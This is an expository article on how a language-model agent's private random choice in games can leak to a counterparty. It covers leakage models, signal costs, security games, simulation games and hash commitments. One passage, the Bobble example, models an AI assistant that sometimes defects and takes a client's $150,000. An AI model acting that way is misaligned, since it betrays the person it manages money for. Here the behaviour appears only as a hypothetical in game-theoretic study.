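# How an agent's private random choice can leak before the other side moves

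## Why a random choice must stay private, and how a language-model agent makes one

In game theory, a mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action a player could take and leaves the pick to chance. Players have reason to use one when the other side, the counterparty, gains by predicting their action. Tax offices audit at random so that evaders cannot plan around the audits, and shops hold sales at irregular times so that customers and rivals cannot wait for them. The random pick and the action picked are both called the draw. A mixed strategy protects a player only if the counterparty does not learn the draw before moving. Keeping the draw private is an old problem, but it takes a new form for software agents built on language models, because they make their choices by writing text, on machines that other people run, and often in view of the counterparty.

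The smallest game in which a private random choice matters is matching pennies. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. Suppose the agent wins 1 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match, and the counterparty's payoff is the reverse, so the game is zero-sum. An agent that always lays down heads loses every round once the counterparty notices. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin, heads earns the counterparty an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and so do tails and any mixture of the two. This holds even if the counterparty has read the agent's instructions and knows the odds are 50/50.

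If the counterparty sees the agent's coin before laying down its own, it plays the same side and wins 1 every round. After a hundred rounds the agent is down 100. If its choices had stayed hidden, the same strategy and the same fair coin would have left the agent about even, give or take 10 or so.

The 0 in this example is the value of the game: the expected payoff that a player in a zero-sum game can guarantee with its best mixed strategy. Here the best mix is 50/50 and no other. If the agent plays heads with probability p, a counterparty that knows p can take |2p − 1| per round, so a 60/40 habit costs the agent 0.2 a round even if no single draw ever gets out. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that once both players may mix, it makes no difference who goes first. Emek (2009), in a talk titled *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, writes the theorem as

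max over p of min over j of Σᵢ p(i)·M(i, j) = min over q of max over i of Σⱼ q(j)·M(i, j)

where M(i, j) is the row player's payoff when the row player picks row i and the column player picks column j. On the left, the row player announces its probabilities p and the column player answers with the column that hurts most. On the right, the column player announces its probabilities q first. Both sides come to the same number, the value. But the row player announces only p, never the row i that comes out of the draw.

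Alon, Emek and colleagues, in the paper *Adversarial Leakage in Games*, point out that the guarantee assumes a private draw, and that competitors will try to break the privacy, by industrial espionage if need be. Their model puts the events in order:

1. The player settles on its probabilities, and the adversary settles on which yes-or-no facts about the draw it will learn.
2. The player draws.
3. The adversary learns those facts and picks its move.
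4. Both collect their payoffs.

If the other side can learn no facts about the agent's choice, ordinary game theory applies. In matching pennies, one fact (whether the choice is heads) reveals the whole choice. A partial or unreliable leak harms the agent less than a full one, but it is seldom harmless.

The exposure window is the time between the agent's draw and the counterparty's binding move. In the model of Alon and colleagues, it runs from the draw in step 2 to the adversary's move in step 3. The window stays open as long as the counterparty can still change its move, even if it has already typed one.

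### Policy, prediction and observation

A counterparty might have any of three kinds of knowledge that are easily confused. It might know the agent's policy, meaning the probability of each choice. It might have predicted the draw before it took place, or observed it afterwards.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) uses rock-paper-scissors to distinguish a player's policy from the move drawn from it. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to analyze the robot first. The robot uses an internal random number generator to play each move with probability 1/3. Learning these probabilities doesn't help Alice, but if the analysis also predicts the generator's output, she wins every game.

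So how useful a prediction is depends on how well the predictor can foresee the source of chance. If nobody outside can foresee it, the best prediction in matching pennies is right half the time, and the counterparty is no better off than if it knew only the policy. A prediction from someone who can foresee the source is as useful as seeing the coin.

Kovařík and colleagues then give Bob three robots, one that only plays rock, one that only plays paper and one that only plays scissors, and he picks one at random to send. Either kind of analysis now gives Alice the exact move. Bob's overall strategy is as random as before, but he makes the draw when he picks the robot, before Alice examines it, so she observes his move rather than predicting it. The exposure window has been open since the robot left Bob's house. An agent whose written instructions already contain its next move is in the same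 position.

*Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2024) opens with an example from tennis. Andre Agassi worked out that Boris Becker stuck out his tongue just before tossing the ball to serve. On serves from the deuce court (the server's right-hand side), a tongue in the middle of the lip meant a serve up the middle or at the body, and a tongue in the corner meant a serve out wide. Becker used to tell his wife, "it's like he reads my mind." Becker had already chosen where to serve, and his tongue showed the choice while Agassi still had time to move.

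Once the counterparty has observed the draw, the game is no longer simultaneous, because the counterparty moves second. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2018) likewise distinguishes sequential from simultaneous games by whether knowledge of one player's action can affect the other's choice. Clock time doesn't matter, so two players who lay down their coins an hour apart are still playing a simultaneous game if the first coin stays covered, but the game is sequential if the slower player sees the faster one's coin, even when both act within the same second. Kuhle uses a similar idea to resolve a chicken-and-egg problem. Two players who act at the same instant can't respond to each other's actions, because each action would have to come before the other. But an action has a preparation and an execution, and a player can respond to the other's preparation.

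A leaked draw differs from Newcomb's problem in the order of events, even though both can involve a predictable agent. In Newcomb's problem, a being with a superb record of predicting people offers a player two boxes. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The being has finished before the player chooses, so the choice cannot change what is in the closed box, yet it is strong evidence of what is there. With a leaked draw, the agent draws first, and the leak lets the draw cause the counterparty's move. Reasoning from causes and reasoning from evidence therefore give the same answer, and the agent loses because the counterparty learns the draw before moving.

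When Robert Nozick first published Newcomb's problem in 1969, he included a rule about randomizing. If the being predicts that the player will consciously leave the choice to chance, for example by flipping a coin, it puts nothing in the closed box. The rule penalizes the plan to randomize, so the being doesn't have to predict how the coin will land. In matching pennies, randomizing is the best plan and carries no penalty, so the agent is at a disadvantage only if the other player learns the result before moving.

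### How a language model makes a draw

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the usual formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

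Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. In their toy example, a customer-support agent has four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, these become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The leading token's probability rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2.

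To pick a token, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses the token whose part of that interval contains the number. If "heads" has the lower half and "tails" the upper half, 0.31 gives heads. The software can also skip the random number and take the most likely token every time, which is roughly what a temperature of 0 means in practice. An agent that runs this way has no mixed strategy unless it gets randomness from somewhere else, because the same input text produces the same move, apart from the effects of small numerical differences.

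Programs usually report token probabilities as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. A certainty has a log-probability of 0, an even chance about −0.69, and a chance of 1 in 100 about −4.61. Adding the log-probabilities of successive tokens gives the log-probability of the whole passage, which makes it easier for an observer to combine many small clues.

The number that decides the pick normally comes from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose whole output follows from its starting number, the seed. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, distinguishes two views of this process. On the literal view, the model runs on a deterministic machine and only appears to behave by chance. On the idealized view, each token is a random event with the stated probabilities, and the underlying machinery does not matter. The idealized view is good enough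 when the counterparty cannot get the seed. The literal view matters when the counterparty has the model, the exact input text, the sampling settings, the state of the generator and the same numerical set-up. The output is then a deterministic function of its inputs, as Hydari and Iqbal put it in their formal account, so the counterparty can compute the draw before the agent makes it.

An agent runs the model in a loop. Software parses the model's finished text into an action, carries it out, and adds the result to what the model reads next. Many of these actions are tool calls, which are requests in a set format for another program to do something, such as look up an order, submit a move, or return a random number. One sampled token can therefore decide which move the agent submits. Hydari and Iqbal also explain that longer output usually takes longer because the model cannot start on the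 next token until it has the previous one.

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and a conversation partner does not normally see it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes, and reports that the three commercial providers among his sources returned only summaries of the reasoning. The hidden reasoning still consists of tokens, which take the model time to write.

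Where the draw takes place, and so when it can first leak, depends on how the agent works. In Foster's experiments with reasoning switched off, the model answered with a single token, so sampling that token was the draw. A model that reasons first will often have settled on a letter in its working text, and its last token merely copies the letter out. Foster also gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, up to four times per decision. A model that uses it to play "heads if below 0.5" makes its draw outside itself, but the number then appears in the text the model reads. Foster's prompt told the models that the final answer counted and the tool's result did not. Anyone who saw the number would have had a very strong hint about the move, but not proof, since the model could ask for another number or ignore the one it had. The tool is worth the extra exposure because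 Foster found, as did Yang and Zhang (2025) in *Failure to Mix*, that models without one often work out the right probabilities and then fail to follow them.

### Who may be watching

The counterparty is seldom the only party in a position to notice something. What each observer can see follows from where it sits.

| Observer | What it can see | How the counterparty could come to know it |
|---|---|---|
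| Chat partner | The visible text, and when each piece of it arrives | The chat partner often is the counterparty |
| Caller of the API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) | The same, plus token counts and, where the provider offers them, token probabilities | The counterparty calls the model itself, or can read the caller's logs |
| Platform running the game | Everything that either player submits, and when | A bug, a careless display or an employee shows a move too early |
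| Network eavesdropper | The size and timing of encrypted packets, without their content | The counterparty listens in, or pays somebody who does |
| Program on the same hardware | Side effects of the agent's computing, such as processor load and use of shared memory | The counterparty rents space on the same machine |

A leak matters only if it reaches the counterparty, directly or through someone else, within the exposure window. Suppose the agent draws at noon and submits its move two seconds later, and the counterparty has until 12:30 to lock in its own. The platform then holds the agent's move for almost half an hour, and one message from an employee to the counterparty is enough to make the agent lose the round. An eavesdropper who needs an hour to work out the same move from packet sizes is too late to affect the round.

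Late information can still improve the counterparty's estimate of the agent's policy. This doesn't hurt an agent that already plays the best mix and makes a fresh draw each round. An agent does lose if it reuses an old draw, or if the late information includes the seed of a generator it is still using.

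## What a leak costs, and how to play when it cannot be stopped

An agent that cannot close every leak needs to know how much each one costs. That depends on how far an observation shifts the counterparty's beliefs, and Bayes' theorem gives the answer in one line if odds take the place of probabilities:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of two possible draws before the observation, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one draw than under the other.

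Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin for matching pennies, and it pauses before answering in 30% of the rounds where it drew heads and 20% of the rounds where it drew tails. A pause has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 in favor of heads, so it raises the odds of heads from even to 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance. If there are several clues and they are independent given the draw, their likelihood ratios multiply. Five clues that each have a ratio of 1.5 in favor of heads raise the odds to 7.6 to 1, which is an 88% chance.

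Signal accuracy, written q, puts a whole signal into one number: the probability that the counterparty's best guess about a two-way, equally likely draw is right. In matching pennies the counterparty wins 1 with probability q and loses 1 with probability 1 − q, so the signal earns it q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 per round. At q = 0.6 the agent loses 0.2 a round. Over a hundred rounds that is 20, about twice the distance that luck alone would usually move the total. (In practice an estimate of q comes from recording many rounds and counting correct guesses.)

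The counterparty's best rule is to guess heads after a pause and tails otherwise. It is then right in 30% of the heads rounds and 80% of the tails rounds, so q is 0.55 and the agent loses 0.1 a round. This q is lower than the 60% after a pause because most rounds have no pause. A rare but decisive leak can do more harm. If the counterparty sees the coin outright in one round out of five and learns nothing in the other four, q = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the agent loses 0.2 a round, the same as if every round gave a hint that was right 60% of the time.

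A leaked signal helps the counterparty only if it changes what the counterparty does, so a leak does not always add to the loss from a predictable habit. An agent that plays heads 60% of the time already loses 0.2 a round to a counterparty that knows the habit. If the counterparty also gets a signal that is 60% accurate, the loss is still 0.2. When the signal points to heads, the counterparty plays heads, as it would have anyway. When it points to tails, the posterior odds are 3/2 × 2/3 = 1, so the counterparty gains nothing by switching.

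A counterparty should therefore pay at most 2q − 1 per round for a signal about a fair coin. In *Games with Espionage*, Solan and Yariv study players who can buy noisy information about each other's decisions, and find that this option changes the equilibrium outcomes.

### Leaks counted in yes-or-no facts

When an agent has many possible moves, Alon and colleagues measure the leak by b, the number of yes-or-no facts the counterparty learns about the draw. In their games the agent gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the value of the game is the agent's chance of success. The b facts sort the agent's moves into at most 2^b groups, and the counterparty learns which group contains the draw.

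The model comes in two versions. In the strong model, the agent chooses its mix first, and the counterparty knows the mix when it chooses which facts to learn. In the weak model, the counterparty chooses the facts first, and the agent knows that choice when it picks its mix.

Take a game of value 1 − ε, where ε is small. An agent that plays its usual best mix succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2^b·ε, even in the strong model. The proof is short:

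1. By the definition of value, the agent fails with probability at most ε against any single reply.
2. A counterparty that knows the group can choose a different reply for each group, but with 2^b groups it uses at most 2^b replies.
3. Whenever the agent fails, it fails against one of these replies, and each of them accounts for a probability of at most ε.
4. So the agent fails with probability at most 2^b·ε.

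The agent does not have to know which facts leak, or how many.

In some games, the agent's guarantee can be calculated exactly. Suppose the agent hides in one of 16 places, chosen with equal probability, and a seeker can look in one. Without a leak, the agent stays hidden with probability 15/16. Each leaked yes-or-no fact can halve the number of places the seeker has to consider.

| Facts leaked | Places left to consider | Chance that the agent stays hidden | General ceiling, (15/16)^(2^b) |
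|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.772 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.597 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.356 |

The first fact raises the seeker's chance of finding the agent by 0.0625, and the fourth raises it by 0.5. A broad question and a narrow one help the seeker equally here. After asking "Is it in the first eight places?", the seeker has a 1 in 8 chance of finding the agent. After asking "Is it in place 1?", the seeker finds the agent 1 time in 16 and otherwise guesses among the other 15 places, so the total chance is also 1 in 8.

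The last column is an upper limit that Alon and colleagues prove for every game with payoffs of 0 and 1. If the game's value is v, no mix can guarantee the agent more than v^(2^b) in the strong model. Whatever mix the agent uses, the counterparty has a reply that holds the agent's chance of success to v or less. The draws that survive this reply form a mix of their own, so a second reply lets at most a fraction v of them through. Repeating this gives the counterparty a list of 2^b replies, and the agent's draw beats all of them with probability at most v^(2^b). The b leaked bits are enough to name a reply on the list that defeats the actual draw, if there is one. One leaked bit therefore reduces the agent's chance of success from v to at most v^2. At v = 0.5, one bit brings it down to at most 0.25 and two bits to at most 0.0625.

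Together, the two results put the danger point near b = log₂(1/ε). An agent hiding in one of about a million places (2^20) stays hidden 99.9% of the time after ten leaked facts, 97% after fifteen, 50% after nineteen, and never after twenty.

The counterparty may need to learn far fewer bits than it takes to name the agent's move. Naming one of 1,000 moves takes ten bits, but if the game has value 1/2, four well-chosen yes-or-no facts about the move reduce the agent's chance of success to 0, whatever its mix. Four facts distinguish 16 cases, so the counterparty can prepare 16 replies. If the agent plays all 1,000 moves with equal probability, its chance of success is then at most (1/2)^16, about 1 in 65,000. That chance must also be a multiple of 1/1,000, so it is 0. Each move therefore loses to at least one of the 16 replies, so the agent's chance is 0 under any other mix too.

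The agent does better in the weak model, because it can prepare for a particular leak. Its best plan is to group its moves by the answer each would leak and draw only from the group in which it does best. The leaked answer is then always the same, so the counterparty learns nothing new from it. If the hiding agent knows that the seeker will ask about place 1, it avoids place 1 and stays hidden with probability 14/15, against 0.875 for an agent that didn't know. A seeker who expects this will instead ask whether the agent is in a given half of the places, which brings the probability back to 0.875.

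Knowing what will leak can be a much greater advantage in larger games. Alon and colleagues prove that in some games where the agent has m moves, leaking almost log₂ log₂ m facts barely hurts an agent that knows what will leak, while in the strong model each extra fact squares the agent's chance of success. If a few more facts leak, the agent gets 0 in both models.

This theory describes the worst case, in which the counterparty picks the most damaging facts available and the answers are never wrong. A real observer gets whatever the agent's behavior happens to reveal. The counts are most useful as a limit on the damage, because a one-bit leak cannot do more harm than the worst possible bit.

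An agent can also protect itself without knowing which of its random bits have leaked, as long as the leak exposes only those bits and not the finished move. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) treats a repeated game in which the opponent learns a fraction α of a player's random bits. A player who knew which bits had leaked would discard them and use the rest. The paper proves that she can secure the same payoff without knowing. A simple example shows how this could work. If a move depends on whether the sum of three fair bits is odd or even, an opponent who knows only two of them cannot predict the move better than chance. With α = 0.1 and independent leaks, the opponent knows all three bits only once in a thousand moves. The drawback is that each move uses three random bits.

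### How the best mix changes

In matching pennies, 50/50 stays a best mix however accurate the signal is. Most games are less symmetrical, and in those games an agent that expects a leak should change its probabilities.

Take a zero-sum game in which Row, the agent, chooses Top or Bottom, and Column, the counterparty, chooses Left or Right. These are Row's payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
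| Top | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 1 | 0 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, its average payoff is 1 − p against Left and 2p against Right. These are equal at p = 1/3, so with no leak Row plays Top a third of the time and gets 2/3.

Now suppose Column receives a signal that names Row's actual move with probability 0.6, whichever move it is. Column can follow it, playing Left on "Top" and Right on "Bottom". Row then gets a payoff only when the signal is wrong, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if it drew Top and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 if it drew Bottom. The average is 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p, which is 0.533 at the old mix.

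Row can do better by playing Top more often, up to the point where Column does equally well by ignoring the signal and always playing Left. That happens when 0.4 + 0.4p = 1 − p, so p = 3/7 and Row gets 4/7, or about 0.571. The prior odds of Top are then 3 to 4. A "Bottom" signal multiplies them by 2/3, giving odds of 1 to 2, or a one-third chance of Top, which leaves Column indifferent between Left and Right. A "Top" signal makes Left the better choice. Column can therefore always play Left without losing anything, so the signal does not help it.

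The same calculation works for any accuracy q. Row's best share of Top is q/(2 − q), which gives a payoff of (2 − 2q)/(2 − q).

| Signal accuracy q | Row's payoff with the old mix | Best share of Top | Row's payoff with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.538 | 0.462 |
| 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.133 | 0.818 | 0.182 |
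| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If Row switches to 3/7 and there is no leak, it gets 0.571 instead of 0.667, a loss of 0.095. At q = 0.6, switching gains 0.038 if there is a leak, so it raises Row's expected payoff only if Row puts the chance of a leak above 5/7, or about 71%.

The best mix depends on the kind of leak as well as its accuracy. Suppose Column sees Row's move outright in one round out of five and learns nothing in the rest. For a fair coin, this leak also has q = 0.6. Row gets 0 whenever Column sees its move, whatever it played, so only the other four rounds matter when choosing a mix. The old mix is still best for those rounds, and it gives 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.533 overall. Row can reduce its loss by changing its mix only when the leak is steady.

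An agent that keeps its old mix after a leak can end up never succeeding. Alon and colleagues construct a game with nine moves for the agent and fourteen replies. The first move beats replies 1 to 7, and the second beats replies 8 to 14. Without a leak, the only best mix is a coin toss between these two moves, which succeeds half the time. If one fact leaks, namely which of the two moves the agent chose, it never succeeds. Each of the other seven moves beats only three replies in each half, so an agent that spreads its play evenly over them succeeds 3/7 of the time without a leak. But for any two replies, at least one of the seven moves beats both. A counterparty that learns one fact can use only two replies, so the agent still succeeds at least 1/7 of the time.

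Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024), in *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games*, study a more general kind of noise. A leader commits to a mix, and a follower sees the leader's actual move through a noisy channel. To find its best reply, the follower weights each possible move by the leader's probability of playing it times the likelihood ratio of what the follower saw. The leader's loss provably lies between the ordinary value of the game and the loss it would suffer if the follower saw everything.

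In one of their examples, the follower's two replies earn it 8 or −2 against the leader's first move, and −6 or 2 against the second. If noise hides the leader's move completely, the leader plays its first move about 45% of the time and loses about 0.22 per game. If the follower sees the move clearly, the leader does best to play its second move every time and lose 2. Between these extremes, the loss falls steadily as the noise grows. A leak harms only an agent that needs to be unpredictable. In another of their examples, the leader has one move that is better against every reply, so it plays that move with or without a leak, and the leak does it no harm.

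### Draws with several parts

An agent often makes several random choices at once, such as which sites to guard tonight, and one may leak while the others stay hidden. The damage then depends on how much the leaked choice reveals about the rest.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a defender has two guards for four targets. An attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy and attacks one target. If target 1 or 2 is attacked, the defender gains 1 if a guard is there and loses 2 if not. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gains 2 or loses 1. With no leak, the defender guards targets 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and targets 3 and 4 one-third of the time each. The defender's expected payoff is then 0 whichever target is attacked.

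Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. The many ways the defender can keep the same four probabilities no longer give the same result.

- The defender guards 1 and 2 together with probability 2/3, and 3 and 4 together with probability 1/3. A guard at target 1 now means that 3 and 4 are open, and the defender loses 1. No guard there means that target 1 is open, and the defender loses 2. The average is −4/3.
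- The defender uses all six possible pairs: {1, 2} with probability 10/27, {3, 4} with 1/27, and each of the other four with 4/27. If the attacker sees a guard at target 1, its best attack on any other target costs the defender only 1/3. If it sees none, the defender still loses 2. The average is −8/9.
- The defender always guards target 1 and sends the other guard to target 2 with probability 5/9, or to 3 or 4 with probability 2/9 each. The average is −1/3, which Xu and colleagues state is the best possible.

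The first two plans put a guard at each target equally often. They differ only in the correlation between targets, meaning how much a guard at one target changes the odds of a guard at another, and this alone makes a difference of 4/9. In the best plan, the visible part of the draw never varies, as in the weak model of Alon and colleagues. The attacker watches target 1, always sees a guard, and learns nothing about where the other guard is.

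Correlation also makes the problem much harder to compute. Without a leak, a defender needs only one probability per target, and a computer can find the best ones quickly. With a leak, the defender also needs the probability that both targets in each pair are guarded, and some tables of pair probabilities don't correspond to any real mix. Xu and colleagues prove that optimizing over the valid tables is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. They show that a fast method would also solve a known hard problem, finding the most densely connected group of k points in a network. If only a few known targets can leak, the problem becomes manageable again, because only the pairs that include a leaky target matter.

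The approximate methods keep each target's usual probability of protection and randomize the rest as much as possible. The standard method, comb sampling, puts the targets in a fixed order and uses at most n + 1 different plans for n targets, so one observation can rule out many of those plans. Shuffling the targets before each draw spreads the same probabilities over an enormous number of plans. Another method computes the mix of plans with the greatest entropy, or unpredictability, that still gives each target its usual probability.

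Xu and colleagues compared these methods on payoffs from the checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and on random games with 20 targets and 10 guards. A leak from a single target greatly lowered the defender's payoff under the standard method. The exact solution reduced that loss to about half its size in the random games and to about 65% in the airport game. It took about three minutes per random game, while the other methods took seconds. If any target could leak, the shuffled method and the greatest-entropy method came close to the exact solution. If the leak could come only from a known set of five targets, the exact solution did almost as well as with no leak.

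The attackers in these tests were simulated and always made the best use of what they saw, so the results measure how well the mixes hold up in the model, not how often real attackers exploit such leaks. Still, shuffling takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which part will leak.

### Mixing over ways of leaking

An agent that cannot avoid leaking information may still be able to vary what it leaks. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) describes games in which the payoff is the information itself. An attacker tries to learn a secret, and a defender chooses which of several systems, each with its own leak, will handle it. The paper defines the secret's vulnerability as the attacker's ability to exploit what it knows, and compares this before and after the attacker sees the system's output. If the secret is a fair coin and the attacker wants to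 guess it, the vulnerability is 0.5 beforehand and q afterwards.

Randomizing helps this defender in a way it would not if the payoff were money. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2022) explain this with two examples in a longer paper also titled *Information Leakage Games*. Someone who wins either 100 or 200 gold coins on the toss of a hidden coin expects 150, whether or not they ever learn how the coin fell. But suppose one oracle always tells the truth and another always lies. An answer from either is perfectly informative to a person who knows which oracle gave it. If a go-between tosses a hidden coin to decide which oracle to ask, the answer carries no information, because "yes" is equally probable whether the true answer is yes or no (a likelihood ratio of 1).

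Mixing two leaky methods in secret therefore never leaks more than the average of the two, and sometimes leaks far less. An agent that sends longer messages after drawing heads could reverse that habit in half of its rounds, chosen at random, and the counterparty could then learn nothing about the draw from the length. This works only if the choice of habit stays hidden. If the counterparty can tell which habit is in use, the leak rises to the average of the two, which here is a full leak.

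The 2022 paper also covers differential privacy, a stricter standard that limits the worst case, whereas the 2017 measure takes an average. Applied to a draw, it requires that no observation be more than e^ε times as probable under one draw as under another. (This ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the ε in the hiding game.) If this cap on the likelihood ratio is 1.5, the accuracy of any signal about a fair coin is at most 0.6, so the loss in matching pennies is at most 0.2 a round.

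### When being read helps

So far the counterparty's gain has been the agent's loss. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can simulate another, meaning that it pays a fixed cost to learn the move the other will actually make. The paper proves that in zero-sum games this ability benefits only the simulator. In other games, the simulated player may benefit too.

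In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects it to defect, so she keeps her money in the bank and neither side earns anything. Bobble then shares some of the assistant's source code, so that Alice can pay $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do.

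This creates a new equilibrium, in which Bobble has the assistant defect 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly with probability 1/6. Each side's probabilities keep the other indifferent:

- Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating, and 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 by defecting.
- For Alice, simulating avoids a loss of $100,000 in 7% of cases, which is worth the $7,000 that it costs.

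Alice ends up $16,250 better off on average and Bobble $25,000 better off. If the price of simulation fell to $3,500, the defection rate would fall to 3.5%, but Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Kovařík and colleagues show that, except at a few break points, a change in the price changes the simulated player's behavior but not the simulator's probabilities.

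Simulation can also hurt the player who does it. In another of their games, Left is better for Column whatever Row does, so Column plays Left, Row plays its best reply, and Row gets 2 while Column gets 1. If Row can find out Column's move in advance with little effort, there is also an equilibrium in which Column nearly always plays Right. Row's best reply to Right gives Row only 1 and Column 2, so Row is worse off than if it could not simulate.

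All this assumes that Alice learns the assistant's actual move, and that the assistant can't tell a simulation from the real game or can't act on the difference. The first assumption fails if the assistant has a source of randomness that Alice can't predict. Kovařík and colleagues (2025) studied this case by letting the simulator learn the other player's mixed strategy but not the move drawn from it. In the basic trust game, the benefit of simulating disappears.

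In their version, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000 for a profit of $40,000, split evenly, and simulating the robot costs her $2,000. If Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates, he will be tempted to submit one that cooperates 99% of the time instead, since Alice would still trust it after reading its probabilities. The same reasoning takes him down to about 83%, where Alice's expected profit from trusting is just above zero. But then Alice can't earn back the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulating she won't lend. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, reading only the probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both players.

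Alice does better if she can trust the robot partially. Suppose she has an option that earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice will switch to this safer option and Bob will earn less, so he stops at 88%. At that rate, full trust still earns Alice almost $6,000 on average, enough to pay for the simulation. There is then an equilibrium in which both sides profit, although Bob sometimes submits a robot that always defects. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, it is NP-hard to decide whether reading the mix adds an outcome that is better for both sides.

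In other games, both players gain when one player's policy can be inspected but the random draw from it stays private. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which Bob can cooperate with Alice but must then keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice can simulate his exact choices, she can predict the password and empty the account, so Bob refuses to cooperate. If she can learn only the probabilities of his choices, Bob picks a random password, and Alice can check that he intends to cooperate without learning the password.

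## Arranging the order of moves so that there is nothing to leak

A better mix only limits the damage from a leak. An agent can often avoid the leak altogether by drawing later. It finishes all its talk with the counterparty, settles on its probabilities, and makes the draw in the last step before it submits the move. This needs no cryptography and adds almost no work.

Suppose the agent and the counterparty exchange forty messages, and the agent then tosses a fair coin. The result can't have affected the messages, because the coin had not yet been tossed, so each message was equally probable whether the coin later landed heads or tails. Each message therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do all forty together. The odds of heads stay even, however closely the counterparty reads the messages or times the replies.

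This holds only if the coin is independent of the chat, and a language model can easily break that condition. If the model picks its move by sampling a token, the chat is part of its input and can shift the probabilities. A model pushed to 70% heads loses an average of 0.4 a round against a counterparty that knows about the push. Drawing later doesn't fix this, because the problem is a predictable policy rather than a leaked draw. A model that writes hidden reasoning during the chat may also settle on a move there, well before the intended draw. And if the move comes from a pseudorandom generator whose seed was already set, anyone who has the seed can predict the move.

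An agent can avoid all three problems by keeping the random draw out of the model's text. The model sets its probabilities and passes them to a small program. The program takes a fresh random number from the operating system, picks the move and submits it in the same step.

The submission itself remains exposed, because the platform holds it until the counterparty has moved. The agent can wait to submit until just before the deadline, but a slow response or a dropped connection may make it too late. In matching pennies, the agent loses 1 if the counterparty sees its move, and also loses 1 if it misses the deadline and a missed move counts as a loss. Waiting therefore helps only if it cuts the chance of exposure by more than it raises the chance of missing the deadline.

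An honest platform can keep the first move hidden until the second has been made. In the experiments of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), one program runs both players. It collects a message from each agent before showing either message, then prompts each agent for an action without showing it the other's. The paper calls this loop "sequential in execution but simultaneous in strategic information." Each agent makes its random choice after the messages are exchanged, and only the program receives the first agent's action before the second agent chooses. But a single line of code that added the first agent's action to the second agent's history would make the game sequential.

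Drawing late doesn't help if the counterparty can see the agent's submission before making its own. In that case the players need a sealed move, which one side commits to now and reveals later.

### Sealing a move with a hash

A trusted platform can hold a sealed move, and players without one can use a hash function. This is a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a slightly different text gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to an unpredictable text, or to find two texts with the same hash. The steps are:

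1. The agent draws its action, say heads.
2. It gets a long random string, the salt, from a secure random number generator.
3. It joins its own name, the round number, the action and the salt into one text, and sends the counterparty the hash of that text.
4. The counterparty makes its move.
5. The agent sends the action and the salt.
6. The counterparty hashes the same text itself and checks that the result matches.

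A seal has to be hiding and binding. Hiding means the counterparty learns nothing about the action from the seal before the reveal. Binding means the agent cannot later open the seal to a different action.

Without the salt, the hash commits the agent to its choice but doesn't hide it. The counterparty can hash "heads" and "tails" and see which result matches the one it received, without reversing the function. It could test a thousand possible actions almost as quickly. A four-digit decimal salt raises the work to 20,000 hashes, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. With a random 128-bit salt, a counterparty that tried a trillion hashes per second would need about 10^19 years.

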